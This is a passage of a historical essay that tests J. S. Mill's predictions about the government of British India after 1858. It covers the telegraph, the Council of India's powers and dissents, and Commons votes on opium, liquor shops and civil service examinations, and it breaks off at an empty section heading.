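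Written reports also preserved some knowledge when ministers left, provided that someone in power read them. In 1874 the Duke of Argyll, who had just left the India Office, told the Lords that every minister since the rebellion, however short his term, had faced a serious scarcity somewhere in India. According to Hansard, he said that three official reports on earlier famines now contained the main lessons, and that the report on Orissa was the most complete. Its principal author, Sir George Campbell, was by then governing Bengal. When the rains failed there in 1873, Campbell raised the alarm on 25 October, and the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, announced relief measures within two weeks. Argyll was defending his own record and Northbrook's, but the dates show that the government responded faster than it had in 1865–66.

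### What the telegraph changed

Mill argued that London was too far away to reverse most decisions made in India. That argument weakened in 1870, when a submarine cable through the Red Sea gave Britain a direct telegraph line to India. A Secretary of State could now hear of a proposal and forbid it before anyone had acted. An earlier, less direct telegraph service had already carried messages during the Orissa famine.

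Argyll was the first minister able to use it, and he disliked what it encouraged. He called it "an immense temptation" to take over work that could only be done in India, and warned against "fussy telegrams". He described the home government as one of control, with no machinery of its own to carry out policy. During the scarcity of 1873 he made one or two suggestions and asked one or two questions, but otherwise left the matter to Northbrook and Campbell.

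The telegraph did bring more business to London and let ministers veto India's proposals faster. *The Mutiny*, drawing on Sir John Strachey, a retired Indian official, reports that by the late nineteenth century the government in India could make fewer final decisions by itself, but also that the Secretary of State "initiated almost nothing". Outside large questions of policy and finance, he mostly answered what India sent him, and the government in India was close to independent on domestic matters as long as it did not ask for much more money.

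Morley was the main exception. He came to the India Office in 1905 without having served there before, and by several accounts no Secretary of State reprimanded a Viceroy more often. The cable was only one reason he intervened so much, because the left wing of his party was pressing him and India was in violent agitation over the partition of Bengal. Lord George Hamilton had used the same cable for eight years without earning that reputation. Even after Morley, large changes could begin in India. In 1911 the Viceroy and his council proposed moving the capital from Calcutta to Delhi, and the cabinet adopted the proposal.

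The First World War moved more control to London, at least over the campaign in Mesopotamia (now Iraq), which the government in India had managed at first. Ministers and Viceroys ran much of the campaign through private telegrams that bypassed their councils. It went disastrously wrong, and Austen Chamberlain resigned in 1917 after an inquiry criticised how it had been run. Mill had predicted that ministers would be gone before the results of their decisions appeared, and in this case Chamberlain, who was in office when they appeared, took the blame for a situation that others had largely created.

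### Interference or deference?

Mill seems to have expected ignorant ministers to meddle, but for most of the period they left India to the Viceroy and his officials. The two most assertive ministers were not obviously ignorant. Morley was a distinguished writer who became absorbed in Indian business, and Salisbury was in his second term at the India Office when he pushed through a new policy on the Afghan frontier against the advice of men with long experience of India. Lord Cromer, who had worked for Northbrook, thought Salisbury gave too little weight to such men. This may be because Salisbury had seen officials with long Indian careers miss a famine in Orissa, but that is a guess.

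If London left the details of governing India to officials there, its main job was to judge whether they deserved its trust. Argyll accepted this, and told the Lords that Parliament should hold ministers to account as strictly as it could for "misplaced confidence" in the government of India. By that standard, the worst lapse of the early years came in the winter of 1865–66. If Seymour was right that London approved the Board of Revenue's rules, the minister who misplaced his confidence was probably Charles Wood, who knew more about India than almost anyone else who held the office.

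## Did the Council of India check the minister or screen him?

For about thirty-five years the Council of India restrained the minister on money and on the internal government of India, though seldom on war or foreign policy. From the mid-1890s ministers found it easier to bypass the Council. Mill had argued that a council needed independent members and the right to write the first draft, or it would only shield the minister from blame. But the Council resisted most strongly in the 1870s, after it had lost control of the drafts in 1859 and the right to choose some of its own members in 1869.

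### Three routes for one order

The first fifteen councillors, eight named by the Crown and seven elected by the Company's directors, served during good behaviour, which in practice meant for life. They met weekly, with a quorum of five, and did most of their work in committees. The minister had two votes and decided what to put before the members, who could not initiate measures.

Suppose an Indian prince dies without a son, and the Viceroy asks whether to recognise a boy the prince had adopted or to take over the state. Normally, an official in the India Office drafts a reply and a committee of the Council comments on it. The minister accepts or rejects the comments, then either puts the draft to a meeting of the Council or leaves it for seven days in the council room, where any member can write an objection in the minute book. If a majority object, the minister can still send the reply,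 but he must record his reasons.

If rival claimants are arming their followers, the minister can treat the order as urgent. He sends it at once, records why it could not wait and informs the Council's members, who can object only after it has been sent.

The Act also let the minister send orders about war, peace or negotiations with a prince or state without notifying the Council, if he marked them secret. He could withhold the Viceroy's secret despatches on those subjects from its members as well.

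The Council might still stop the minister if his reply involves spending money. If the reply also grants a pension to the prince's widow, a majority of the Council must agree to the grant, and the minister cannot use the urgent route to avoid the vote. The Act did not make clear what should happen when a secret order cost money.

Something like this happened in 1866, when Lord Cranborne reversed British policy on the succession in Mysore, a state in southern India, without informing the Council, according to Singh (1955), *The Council of India, 1858-1919*, a London doctoral thesis based largely on the Council's own papers. No minister had decided so large a question that way before. Bypassing the Council remained unusual, however. Cranborne's successor, Sir Stafford Northcote, said ministers had probably used the secret power on only two important occasions, and Singh found that after 1874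 ministers usually showed even secret business to the Council's political committee.

### Who wrote the first draft?

The Act gave the minister the initiative, but Lord Stanley, the first Secretary of State, passed much of it to the Council by copying the practice of the old Court of Directors. An official drafted each despatch, and one of the Council's three committees revised it before Stanley saw it. Singh points out that by then the committee was already committed to a view, and the minister saw the question as his councillors did. The committees also chose their own chairmen. For a little over a year, Mill had most of what he wanted despite the Act's terms.

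Stanley also sided with the Council against the Queen over the European troops in India. The Company had kept its own European regiments, and the Council wanted to preserve a separate local force, which it thought would cost less and know the country better. Victoria wanted one army under the Crown. She complained that Stanley gave his councillors' opinion too much weight against hers, and critics called him the minister of the Council, not of the Queen. The matter was still unsettled when he left office. In 1860 his successor, Sir Charles Wood, merged the forces against the Council's wishes.

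Wood thought Stanley's procedure kept him ignorant of what his own officials believed. From late 1859 he saw each draft before it went to a committee, and he chose the chairmen. After the committee commented, the draft came back to him, and he decided which version the full Council would see. Many years later he told Lord Ripon that he had needed to "break in the old Directors", who were becoming masters when they should have been advisers.

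After that there was little open disagreement. Singh describes the Council's book of dissents for Wood's years as a big volume of blank sheets. Wood told the Commons in 1863 that he and the Council had differed only four times in four years, over trivial matters, but he left out the quarrel about the army.

Blank pages could mean that the councillors had given up, as Mill feared. Wood's private secretary explained them more kindly, saying that Wood talked to the members before anyone had put an opinion in writing and dealt with their objections early. Both explanations may be partly true. Sir John Lawrence, who sat on the Council for five years before he became Viceroy, could not remember a minister failing to get a majority on anything important. Wood complained in private that the old India hands liked to interfere in small matters and that he always had to restrain them. He seems to have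 treated the Council as useful advisers, and the record does not show how often he changed a decision to keep its support.

### Did the veto bind the cabinet?

The Council's strongest power was over spending. Clause 41 of the Act barred any "grant or appropriation" of Indian revenue without a majority vote of the Council. Stanley had at first left such a rule out of the third bill. In a speech that Lord Cairns later read to the Lords in 1869, as reported in Hansard, Stanley said that such a veto would be "illusory rather than real" and so would serve only as a screen. Mill had used the word "screen" in the petition a few months before Stanley's speech, but Stanley used it against a safeguard that Mill wanted.

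Some members of Parliament wanted the Council to have more than a veto. On 25 June 1858, according to Hansard, one proposed adding "in council" after "Secretary of State", so that the Council would share the minister's powers generally. The Act left those powers with the minister, except under clause 41, and nobody defined how far that exception extended. Lord Granville warned at the time that the councillors could now "stop the supplies", as the House of Commons could, and bring the government to a halt.

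The question became a public dispute in 1868. Cranborne, who was now Lord Salisbury, said in a speech at Manchester that the Council had an "absolute and conclusive veto" on every question that involved spending, which meant nearly every question. He spoke from experience, because the Council had resisted a survey he had approved for a road from Burma to China, which British chambers of commerce wanted. In March 1869 he told the Lords that the Council could interfere in anything by pleading expense, and called it "an incubus on the minister".

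The Duke of Argyll, who had become Secretary of State in December 1868, replied in April that the minister was supreme. His argument, recorded in Hansard, began with the younger Pitt. During a scare over war with France in the 1780s, Pitt's government proposed to send four regiments to India. The directors agreed, then refused to pay once the scare had passed. Parliament passed an Act declaring that the Board of Control could make them pay. To calm fears of corruption, Pitt added clauses that stopped the Board from raising salaries or awarding gratuities in India on its own authority.

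Argyll thought clause 41 also served to stop a minister from buying support with Indian money. The minister could still order any service he thought India needed. The government in India would pay for it there, and the Council could not cancel the payment. The government's lawyers agreed with Argyll.

Cairns, a former Lord Chancellor, answered ten days later that the clause should be read literally. He argued that on Argyll's reading, a minister could order railways, canals and barracks costing millions against the Council's wishes, and none of it would count as an appropriation. Cairns admitted that on his own reading, a minister might have to tell Parliament that his councillors, whom Parliament could not hold to account, had refused to pay for something India needed.

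Lord Hatherley, the Lord Chancellor, sided with Argyll. He said the Act had transferred the Board of Control's powers to the minister, including the power to make war, and it would make no sense if a majority of councillors could then refuse to pay for one. He thought the minister could, for example, telegraph orders diverting troops from China to India without asking the Council, whatever it cost. New loans and new railways did need its consent. He thought Parliament should leave the exact boundary to the good sense of both parties.

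Lord Lyveden remembered the veto's purpose differently. He had prepared Palmerston's bill, which contained a similar veto, and he said it was meant to check spending. British ministers had recently fought a war with Persia for European reasons and charged half the cost to India.

According to Hansard, Argyll conceded by the end of the debate that a minister would need the Council's consent to borrow for large canals and railways, to charge India for British naval squadrons in the Persian Gulf, or to order a subsidy for the ruler of Kabul. These limits went much further than a rule against bribery. But he said that if the Council refused, the minister could appeal to the government and Parliament, which would make the final decision.

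Salisbury, who disliked the Council, said that its powers were enormous. If its veto was that wide, Parliament had a good reason to cut it down. Argyll, who wanted to protect the Council, said that its powers were small, in which case Parliament could leave the veto alone. In May, as Hansard records, Salisbury proposed a clause that would have listed the few kinds of spending for which the minister needed a majority in the Council. He withdrew it, and the extent of the veto remained in doubt.

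Cairns seems to have had the stronger argument about the wording, but later governments behaved as Argyll said they could. *Introductory Remarks Part 3* points out that Salisbury and Cairns later sat in a cabinet that adopted a forward policy on India's frontier, at a cost of millions, without bringing it before the Council. In 1879 Henry Fawcett, a Liberal MP, asked for a Commons committee to examine how the Council controlled spending. Northcote, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that a government could not let the Council overrule it on questions of peace and war.

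Sir Henry Maine, a jurist who sat on the Council, thought its members would be foolish to try to check the minister. In 1880 he wrote that if they ever vetoed the cabinet's policy, both English parties would soon combine to abolish the Council. His argument is hard to answer, because the veto rested on an Act of Parliament that a cabinet normally had the votes to repeal. The Council could therefore use the veto safely only on matters the cabinet cared little about, which left Indian taxpayers least protected against the largest expenses.

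### The men Salisbury chose

Salisbury did get one large change in 1869. Argyll's bill replaced life tenure for new members with ten-year terms, because India was changing quickly and the Council was ageing. Salisbury moved an amendment to end the Council's right to elect some of its own members. The Lords agreed by 89 votes to 53, according to Hansard, and from then on the government chose every new councillor. The same Act took away the Council's share in appointing the Viceroy's councillors. Parliament changed the membership several more times before it abolished the Council.

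| Act | Members | Who chose new members | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | 15 | Crown for eight seats; directors, then the Council, for seven | During good behaviour |
| 1869 | 15 | The government | Ten years |
| 1876 | 15 | The government | Good behaviour for up to three legal or financial experts; ten years for the rest |
| 1889 | 10 to 15 | The government | As in 1876 |
| 1907 | 10 to 14 | The government | Seven years |
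| 1919 | 8 to 12 | The government | Five years |
| 1935 | Council abolished; 3 to 6 advisers | The government | Five years |

Wood, by then Lord Halifax, opposed the 1869 amendment. He said that a strong and independent Council had helped him resist pressure from English interests, for example over contracts that affected the peasants of Bengal. Earl Grey, who had presented the Company's petition eleven years earlier, warned that the minister would have practically no check other than the Council, because his colleagues were too busy to study India and Parliament knew too little about it.

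Mill thought that councillors who owed their seats to the minister would not risk annoying him. The 1870s are a fair test, because Salisbury returned to the India Office in 1874 and thirteen of the fifteen seats happened to fall vacant while he was there. He looked for the ablest men he could find to fill them. According to Singh, they gave him more trouble than their predecessors had given Wood.

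In 1876 the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, proposed a Privy Council for India of princes and high officials, which he hoped would tie the Indian aristocracy to British rule. Salisbury and the cabinet approved, and told the Council of India only when they had settled nearly everything. The Council opposed the plan unanimously. Salisbury could legally have overruled it, but he and the cabinet were afraid that members of Parliament would demand the councillors' minutes and use them against the government. Lytton could only give some princes and officials the title of Councillor of the Empress. The Council's opposition was only part of the reason, since the government's lawyers also thought that the full plan needed an Act of Parliament.

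Lytton next wanted to take the districts on the north-west frontier away from the government of the Punjab and put them under an officer who answered directly to him. Five councillors who knew the region well opposed the plan, and the three who supported it hardly knew the region. Salisbury wrote that going ahead would make it look as if only the fighting men on the Council supported the government. He worked out a compromise in which the new officer would report to the Punjab on civil matters and to the Viceroy on foreign policy. Lytton complained of a minister who "dare not say Boo to all these geese".

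The Council was strongest on small sums. In 1878 it refused Lytton's request to raise the pay of some under-secretaries in India from 1,200 to 1,500 rupees a month, as well as the salaries he wanted for two famine officials. Lord Cranbrook, who had succeeded Salisbury, then tried to let a councillor, Richard Strachey, chair a commission on famine for about £270 a month while still drawing his Council salary. Eight members recorded dissents. Cranbrook carried the proposal with his own two votes, then gave way because he expected to look weak in Parliament. He told Lytton that in money matters the Secretary of State was "very helpless".

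These cases go against Mill's forecast. The Council had not written the drafts, and Salisbury had picked most of its members, yet they made him and Cranbrook back down. One reason may be that most members could not expect to be reappointed. The Act of 1869 normally limited them to one term, and a minister could extend a member's service by five years only if he gave Parliament special reasons. Members were also distinguished men near the end of their careers, so a minister had little else to offer them.

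The recorded dissent was more useful than Mill's other safeguards, but only when Parliament could see it. In March 1876, according to Hansard, a member of the Lords asked how Parliament could judge an order from Salisbury to Lord Northbrook, Lytton's predecessor as Viceroy, without seeing the councillors' objections. Two councillors, Henry Norman and William Muir, attacked Lytton's Afghan policy in letters to the press without waiting for Parliament to ask for their objections, and Cranbrook believed that Muir was supplying the Opposition with material.

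The Council had opposed Lytton's approach to Afghanistan all along, but he ignored its objections and the policy went ahead. In 1878 he also had a law passed to control Indian-language newspapers before the councillors in London knew about it. They thought it would badly damage press freedom, but they approved it afterwards.

### Three witnesses

Halifax, Lord George Hamilton and Sir Alfred Lyall all knew the Council from the inside and found it useful in some way. Halifax had doubted its value in 1858 but changed his mind in office. In the debate of 19 April 1869, recorded in Hansard, he said that any minister who did his duty honestly would never have the slightest difficulty with it. This was praise, but it is also close to what one would expect from a minister whom the Council did not restrain.

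Hamilton's evidence is stronger because it is specific. He had been under-secretary in the 1870s and was later secretary of state for eight years. He thought the Council examined spending far more effectively than the British Treasury did, and that it kept an unbroken record of the reasons for every kind of expense. He also said it had "absolute control" over Indian spending, which cannot be right after the Afghan war. For salaries and the ordinary cost of government, his description agrees with what Singh found in the files.

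Lyall joined in 1888, after governing a large province, and stayed for fifteen years. At first he found the Council depressing. He compared its members to old ships laid up in dock, and wrote that "one can prevent some mischief but do little good". A year later he liked the work better and had more than enough of it. Hamilton called him his right-hand adviser, so Lyall's influence was probably greater than his gloomier letters suggest. He also saw the limits of that influence in 1894, when he and all his colleagues protested in vain against a decision on cotton duties that favoured British manufacturers.

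These men described a council that could slow things down, but only when the minister let it. Maine once wrote a secret warning against the Ilbert bill, a plan to let some Indian judges try Europeans. The Council asked Lord Hartington to send the warning to the Viceroy, but he did not. Hartington's successor told the councillors they should have conveyed it formally themselves.

The clearest evidence from these years on whether the Council shielded the minister is that outsiders blamed it for decisions it had not made. Argyll said that British merchants held the Council responsible for refusing the survey towards China, when he was responsible himself. Salisbury agreed that the Council was often blamed unjustly in this way. Mill had predicted that the public would confuse the Council's responsibility with the minister's, but these ministers were trying to correct the mistake rather than use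 it to escape blame.

### The decline after 1895

Singh disagrees with earlier historians, who mostly thought that the minister could ignore the Council from the start. He dates its greatest influence to the years between 1869 and 1895, followed by a gradual decline until 1919. He thinks it always had little influence on war and imperial policy, but says that these were only a fraction of its work. The evidence from the 1870s supports his view.

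Singh's explanation for the decline is less convincing. He thinks power moved from London to India, especially under Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905. That accounts for some of the decline, but from 1905 Morley drew power towards himself in London, and by one account no minister ever consulted the Council less.

In 1907 Morley appointed the Council's first two Indian members, Krishna Govinda Gupta and Syed Hussain Bilgrami. An Act of the same year shortened terms to seven years, cut salaries to £1,000 and required new members to have left India within the previous five years. These changes brought more recent knowledge of India into the Council, but they may also have made the posts less attractive to the kind of man who had stood up to Salisbury.

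Morley thought some of his councillors reactionary and took advice from people outside the Council. Yet in August 1907 he asked Lord Cromer, who had ruled Egypt in all but name, to join it. He told the Viceroy that Cromer would "give to my council a strength and authority in the public eye" that they would badly need if trouble came. This reason closely fits Mill's idea of a screen. The plan failed because Cromer was a peer, and the Act of 1858 barred anyone who could sit in Parliament from the Council, a rule Mill's side had opposed.

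### Delhi, 1911

On 12 December 1911 King George V announced at a ceremony in Delhi that the city would replace Calcutta as the capital. He also said that the government would reunite Bengal, which Curzon had divided in 1905, create a new province of Bihar and Orissa, and put Assam under a chief commissioner. Parliament had heard none of this beforehand.

Lord Crewe, then Secretary of State, and the cabinet had accepted the Viceroy's proposals. The Council of India agreed as well, but it must have had very little time to consider what they would mean or cost. A new capital meant heavy spending from Indian revenue, on which the Act gave the Council a vote. Curzon later said that the Council's passive acceptance had shown how pliant it was. He had a grievance, since the announcement undid his partition of Bengal, but his criticism seems fair, given that the Council had earlier fought Lytton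 over a few hundred rupees a month.

Crewe, who wanted to change how the Council worked, said in 1913 that it was valuable to him, partly because a minister without such a body would need to be "a Bismarck" to hold his own against the Viceroy and his experts. He added that ministers had very rarely overruled it on matters other than finance. That could mean ministers respected the Council, or that it had stopped objecting.

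His bill of 1914 would have cut the Council to eight or ten full-time members, attached each to a department and made committees the exception. It would also have widened the list of secret subjects that the minister could handle alone. The minister would have chosen two Indian members from a list drawn up by the unofficial members of India's legislative councils. Curzon told the Lords that the plan would turn the Council into "an impotent and costly sham", and they rejected the bill by a large majority. Some of them objected to Indian politicians on a council of experts, so the vote does not prove that the Lords cared mainly about controlling the minister.

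### Private telegrams and Montagu's complaint

Crewe hardly needed the wider secret list, because the private telegrams that ministers exchanged with the Viceroy already bypassed the Council. Some were no longer even in the office, because Morley had taken his away with him.

The Mesopotamia Commission, whose report led Austen Chamberlain to resign in 1917, found that these telegrams had become "almost the regular channel of official inter-communication". Control of the campaign had "narrowed down to two high officials", the minister and the Viceroy, who were both busy with other work and far from the fighting. Neither man's council knew how the expedition was going.

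Chamberlain replied, with good legal grounds, that all the telegrams the Commission criticised concerned war, so he and Crewe could lawfully have marked them secret under the Act of 1858 and kept them from the Council. The government promised to make private telegrams official afterwards wherever possible. But Chamberlain's argument meant that, in wartime, the Council had no right to the information even if everybody followed the rules.

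Edwin Montagu made the opposite complaint in the same debates. He told the Commons that the India Office's whole system was designed to keep the House from controlling India. He said a majority of the Council could overrule the minister on vital matters, and that in one case, which he did not name, it had nearly forced a policy on India that both the Commons and the cabinet opposed. Montagu was not a neutral witness, since he had been under-secretary when the office was planning reforms, and much of Crewe's failed bill seems to have been his idea.

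He and the Commission could both have been right, because they were describing different kinds of business. A minister could run a war by telegram but still needed eight or so elderly men on the Council to approve a payment. This was a poor arrangement, because the Council had a formal power that could embarrass an elected government, but nobody had to tell it about the decisions that did the most damage.

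Montagu became Secretary of State days later, and the Council did not obstruct him. Two of its members, one of them Indian, went with him to India that winter, and the Council unanimously supported the plan for limited self-government that he and the Viceroy published in 1918.

The Government of India Act 1919 cut Council members' terms to five years and their number to between eight and twelve. It also had the British Parliament pay the minister's salary, which had come from Indian revenue. *The Indian Constitution and Its Actual Working* adds that a committee recommended that Britain contribute a yearly sum, fixed for five years from April 1920, to the India Office's other costs. Indian politicians had long wanted to abolish the Council. The Government of India Act 1935 did so and replaced it with a few advisers, whom the minister could consult or ignore on most subjects.

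### Which safeguard failed first?

Some of Mill's conditions were never met, because the Act did not give the Council control of the staff or a majority of members whom the minister had not appointed. The Council's earliest loss was its role in preparing first drafts. Wood ended this in late 1859 by changing the office's procedure, which was easy because Stanley had allowed it only as a habit. The Council lost its elected members ten years later, which required an Act of Parliament.

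Mill would have expected the Council to be too weak to check the minister after 1859, and certainly after 1869. It kept its influence for about a generation longer, probably because recorded dissent mattered more than he thought. Salisbury gave way to councillors who had drafted nothing, because they had seen his plans before he could carry them out and because the Opposition could have used their objections against him. The Council's influence depended on both conditions, but private telegrams and hurried approvals deprived councillors of that early look at his plans, and the Opposition could use their objections only if members of Parliament cared enough about India to ask for the papers.

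Mill was also only partly right about the screen. Morley certainly wanted one, but when ministers had to defend Delhi and Mesopotamia, they cited the powers of the government and the cabinet rather than the Council's approval. They may not have needed the Council's protection very often, since a minister needs a screen only when Parliament is scrutinising him.

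## Did Parliament attend to India, and what happened when it did?

Mill expected Parliament to neglect India and to do harm when it took notice. Until 1919 the House of Commons neglected India much as he had predicted. But when members defeated the government on an Indian question, ministers usually found a way round the vote. Parliament therefore had less chance to do harm than Mill had feared, but also less chance to do good.

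### The end of the charter inquiries

While the Company ruled India, Parliament granted its powers for a fixed term, usually twenty years, and had to examine India before renewing them. Committees questioned witnesses and collected papers, and the next charter Act drew on their reports. Mill gave evidence to the Lords in 1852, during the last of these inquiries. The Company had good reason to take the inquiries seriously, since Parliament could refuse to renew its powers.

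Parliament gave up this arrangement in two steps. The Charter Act of 1853 set no date for the next renewal, so there was no longer a deadline when Palmerston introduced his bill. The Act of 1858 then removed the Company itself. Any later inquiry would have to examine the work of a cabinet minister, whose colleagues normally had a majority in the Commons and little reason to start one.

Parliament instead received a yearly report on India's progress and a set of accounts, and held a debate on them that became known as the India budget. The name was misleading; *The Mutiny* describes these debates as simply reviews of Indian affairs. When the Commons voted money each year for British departments, including ministers' salaries, a member with a complaint could move to cut a minister's salary. Members could not do this to the Secretary of State for India, because Indian taxpayers paid his salary.

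The House debated India on a motion that the Speaker leave the chair, and then went into committee to agree that the accounts showed certain totals. Edwin Montagu, presenting his reform plans as Secretary of State in August 1918, asked how anyone could give reality to a debate on "a Motion so meaningless". He hesitated to think what the constitutional consequences would be if the House rejected the motion (Hansard, 1918). The law did not require a debate at all, as another member had pointed out in a question that June.

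### A tired House in August

Montagu spoke within hours of the end of that part of the session. He said it was a parliamentary tradition for "a tired House of Commons" to spare India a few hours in August, if any. The House had not held an India budget debate for five years, and he had opened the previous four as a junior minister. The war accounts for most of that gap, but the habit of holding the debate in August was older. In 1894, for example, it took place on 14 and 15 August.

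The next year's debate took place on 22 May. Montagu said he could not remember the House ever holding it before the end of May, and he feared that very few members were interested in India's finances (Hansard, *Mr. Montagu's Statement*, 1919). Two weeks later he asked the Commons to approve a new system of government for 315 million people. He still felt he had to remind members of its importance because India, he said, perhaps "looms quite smally" to many of them (Hansard, *Government of India Bill*).

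Montagu wanted to change the system, so he had a reason to describe it harshly. But George Russell, a junior India minister, said much the same while defending it in 1893. He told members it had once been "scarcely less than a scandal" that India interested them so little. According to Hansard, he then congratulated them on managing to "make a House and keep a House" that night, which required forty of the 670 members.

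Attendance was higher when a private member raised a subject that people in Britain cared about. Even so, in four contested votes on India between 1889 and 1893, most members did not take part.

| Date | Subject | Against the government | With the government | Share of the House voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 1889 | Liquor and opium shops in India | 113 | 103 | 32% |
| 3 May 1889 | Opium trade with China | 88 | 165 | 38% |
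| 10 April 1891 | India's opium revenue | 160 | 130 | 43% |
| 2 June 1893 | Civil service examinations in India | 84 | 76 | 24% |

*Government of the Raj 1858-1914*, on Parliament's own website, gives a more flattering account. It says that Parliament's involvement in India increased after 1858, and counts 196 Acts concerning the country by 1947, more than two a year. But many of these Acts each dealt with a single immediate problem, and by 1915 an Act to consolidate the law had to repeal or amend 47 earlier ones. The number of Acts is weak evidence of how many members had thought about them. The strongest evidence of sustained attention is the long debates of 1931 to 1935, near the end of British rule.

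Many people who knew India were content with the neglect. Lord Curzon, as Viceroy, asked in 1904 that nobody trouble his government with "an excessive display of parliamentary affection". The Spectator repeated a worry of Mill's in May 1889, when it wrote that it always dreaded a Commons vote on India because the House in its "profound ignorance" might one day condemn caste or early marriage and cause a revolt.

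### Henry Fawcett's campaign

Henry Fawcett, a professor of political economy at Cambridge, tried for years to make the Commons pay attention to India. He entered the House in 1865 and raised Indian questions so persistently that people called him the "member for India". In 1867 he objected when the government charged Indian taxpayers for a ball it had given in London for the Sultan of Turkey. In 1868 he proposed holding the Indian civil service examination in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay as well as in London. Officials would send the papers out under seal, and the same examiners would rank all the candidates in one list. Sir Stafford Northcote, then Secretary of State for India, gave him what a later member called "a sympathetic refusal".

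Fawcett also pressed for an inquiry into Indian finance, and a select committee of the Commons heard evidence on it between 1871 and 1874. This was the nearest thing to a charter inquiry since 1853. Members could question officials in detail about how they spent India's money. But the inquiry covered only finance, and nobody's powers would lapse if the answers were bad. It also relied heavily on Fawcett, who lost his seat at Brighton in 1874 and took some months to find another.

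The committee did not become a regular institution. Hansard's *East India Revenue Accounts* records that twenty years later Samuel Smith, a Liberal MP who often raised Indian questions, asked for "a full and independent Parliamentary inquiry" into the condition of the Indian people, their taxes and their system of government. In 1895 the government appointed a royal commission, but it covered only India's expenditure and how Britain and India should share certain costs.

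### Liquor and opium shops, 1889

Smith had more success in the Commons on 30 April 1889. With William Caine, a temperance campaigner, he attacked the government of India's system of taxing drink and drugs by selling licences to make and sell them. They argued in their motion that this system had spread distilleries, liquor shops and opium shops to places that had never had them, "in defiance of Native opinion".

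Sir Richard Temple, who had governed Bengal, denied that drunkenness was increasing and said that Smith and Caine were looking at India through "the dark green spectacles of the teetotal cause". But he admitted that the small local stills in Bengal had done more harm than good and ought to go. Sir William Harcourt, a leading Liberal, noticed that Temple expected Indians to close the liquor shops if they ever had the choice. Harcourt thought this settled the matter, since Indians had no representative body in which to debate the question and the Commons had to speak for them. The motion passed by ten votes, according to Hansard.

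*The Mutiny* says that the Secretary of State was able to disregard a Commons resolution of 1889 on the opium trade, but it seems to confuse two votes. It cites the debate of 3 May, three days after Smith's victory, in which Smith attacked the export of opium to China. He lost that vote heavily, and Hansard records no resolution.

The resolution that did pass went out to India, and the Secretary of State followed it with a despatch on 16 May. No reply had come by late July. Temple had said during the debate that the government of India was already abolishing the Bengal stills, so the Commons may have had little to do with any later improvement there.

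### The opium revenue, 1891

The next vote threatened a large part of India's income. The government of India controlled opium poppy growing in Bengal, manufactured the drug and sold it for export, mostly to China. It also taxed opium that came from the princely states on the way to the coast. On 10 April 1891 Sir Joseph Pease, a Quaker industrialist, moved that this system was "morally indefensible". He wanted the government of India to license the crop only for medicine and to stop opium from the princely states crossing British territory.

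In Hansard's *The Indian Opium Traffic*, Pease says he has presented between 400 and 500 petitions within a few days, and lists support from Anglicans, Catholics, Methodists, Baptists and missionaries in China. One petition came from 4,100 inhabitants of India. The Spectator wrote that most members who voted with him had probably followed their consciences.

Pease estimated the cost to India at £3 million a year, and the government estimated it at nearly £6 million. W. H. Smith, the leader of the House, said that members should first promise to use British taxes to cover the loss. Pease agreed to add such a promise. The House then voted on his original motion, and the government lost by thirty votes.

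The vote had only replaced the government's motion with Pease's words, and members still had to approve them. At four minutes to one in the morning Sir Robert Fowler, a relative of Pease, moved to add that Britain would repay India. An Irish member, Timothy Healy, rose at one minute to one and complained that Fowler's speech had been too short. At one o'clock the Speaker adjourned the House, as the rules required, before anyone could vote.

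Three days later the Speaker explained, according to Hansard, that the House had "passed no definite decision". Only the government could readily find time to finish the debate, and on 20 April W. H. Smith, the leader of the House, said he saw no prospect of doing so. Hansard's *The Opium Debate* records him adding that full responsibility for India's finances lay with the government there, which was not "responsible to this House". Palmerston had wanted to remove the Company so that Parliament could hold one minister to account for India, but Smith was now referring members to officials in Calcutta whom they could not question.

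Pease said he was content for the moment because the government had promised to keep reducing the area under poppies. When the Liberals took office in 1892, the new government included fourteen men who had voted with him and none who had voted against him. It still maintained that the Commons had never passed a resolution, though Russell told the House in February 1893 that officials were taking steps to restrict opium consumption in India.

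That September the government appointed a royal commission on opium, which largely supported the existing system. Pease again moved to condemn the trade in May 1895 and lost. The Commons condemned it without a division in 1906, when Morley was at the India Office and willing to act. The next year Britain agreed with China to wind down Indian opium exports over ten years.

### Examinations in India, 1893

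On 2 June 1893 Herbert Paul, a Liberal member, revived Fawcett's proposal to hold the civil service examinations in India as well as in England. An Act of 1833 had promised that religion, birth, descent or colour would not disqualify anyone from office in India, and the Queen had repeated the promise in 1858. But the examination for the senior service took place only in London. Paul estimated that an Indian would have to spend about £1,000 to come and compete, with no certainty of a post. Fewer than twenty of the nearly one thousand men in the service were Indians.

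The Indian National Congress, which had met every year since 1885 to press for reform, had repeatedly asked for the change. Dadabhai Naoroji, its ally in the Commons and the first Indian to sit there, seconded the motion. He read out a confidential minute by Lord Lytton, the former Viceroy, about the claims of educated Indians to high office. Lytton had written, "We have had to choose between prohibiting them and cheating them," and he thought the government had chosen to cheat them.

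Speaking for the India Office, Russell opposed the motion. He argued that an English education formed the character an administrator needed, and that the Indians who did best in examinations, mainly Bengalis, lacked the gift of ruling. He also said the "warlike" peoples of the north would resent them. General Sir George Chesney, a former member of the Viceroy's council, said Parliament should not legislate for the 300 or 400 young men who wanted posts when it had the whole population to consider.

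This resembles Mill's argument that the Indians with advocates in London were seldom the ones who most needed help. But it was a poor defence of the London examination, which tested the same abilities and which an Indian could already sit if his family could pay for the voyage. Russell answered that a young man's willingness to leave home proved his self-reliance, but he also needed money to go.

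The government lost by eight votes, and this time the House passed a resolution. Lord Randolph Churchill, a former Secretary of State for India, complained three days later that it had passed in "a very thin House". Another member asked, according to Hansard, whether the Prime Minister knew that Churchill had not bothered to come and vote.

Gladstone, the Prime Minister, sent the resolution to the government of India in a despatch asking how, and under what conditions, it could be carried out. This sounded like an instruction, but when Arthur Balfour, for the Opposition, asked whether India would have to obey, Gladstone said that nothing prevented the Indian government from making any observations it liked. Hansard records the exchange under *Indian Civil Service Examinations*. Several members of the Council of India disagreed with the despatch, and the government promised to publish their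 opinions.

In April 1894, after hearing from India, the government announced that there were "insuperable objections". It preferred to promote Indians who had done well in junior posts. Caine asked whether ministers would now invite the House to rescind its resolution, and Hansard records the answer as "No, Sir". The resolution stood, but the government did not act on it. No examination for the service took place in India until 1922.

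### The wrong place, or no power?

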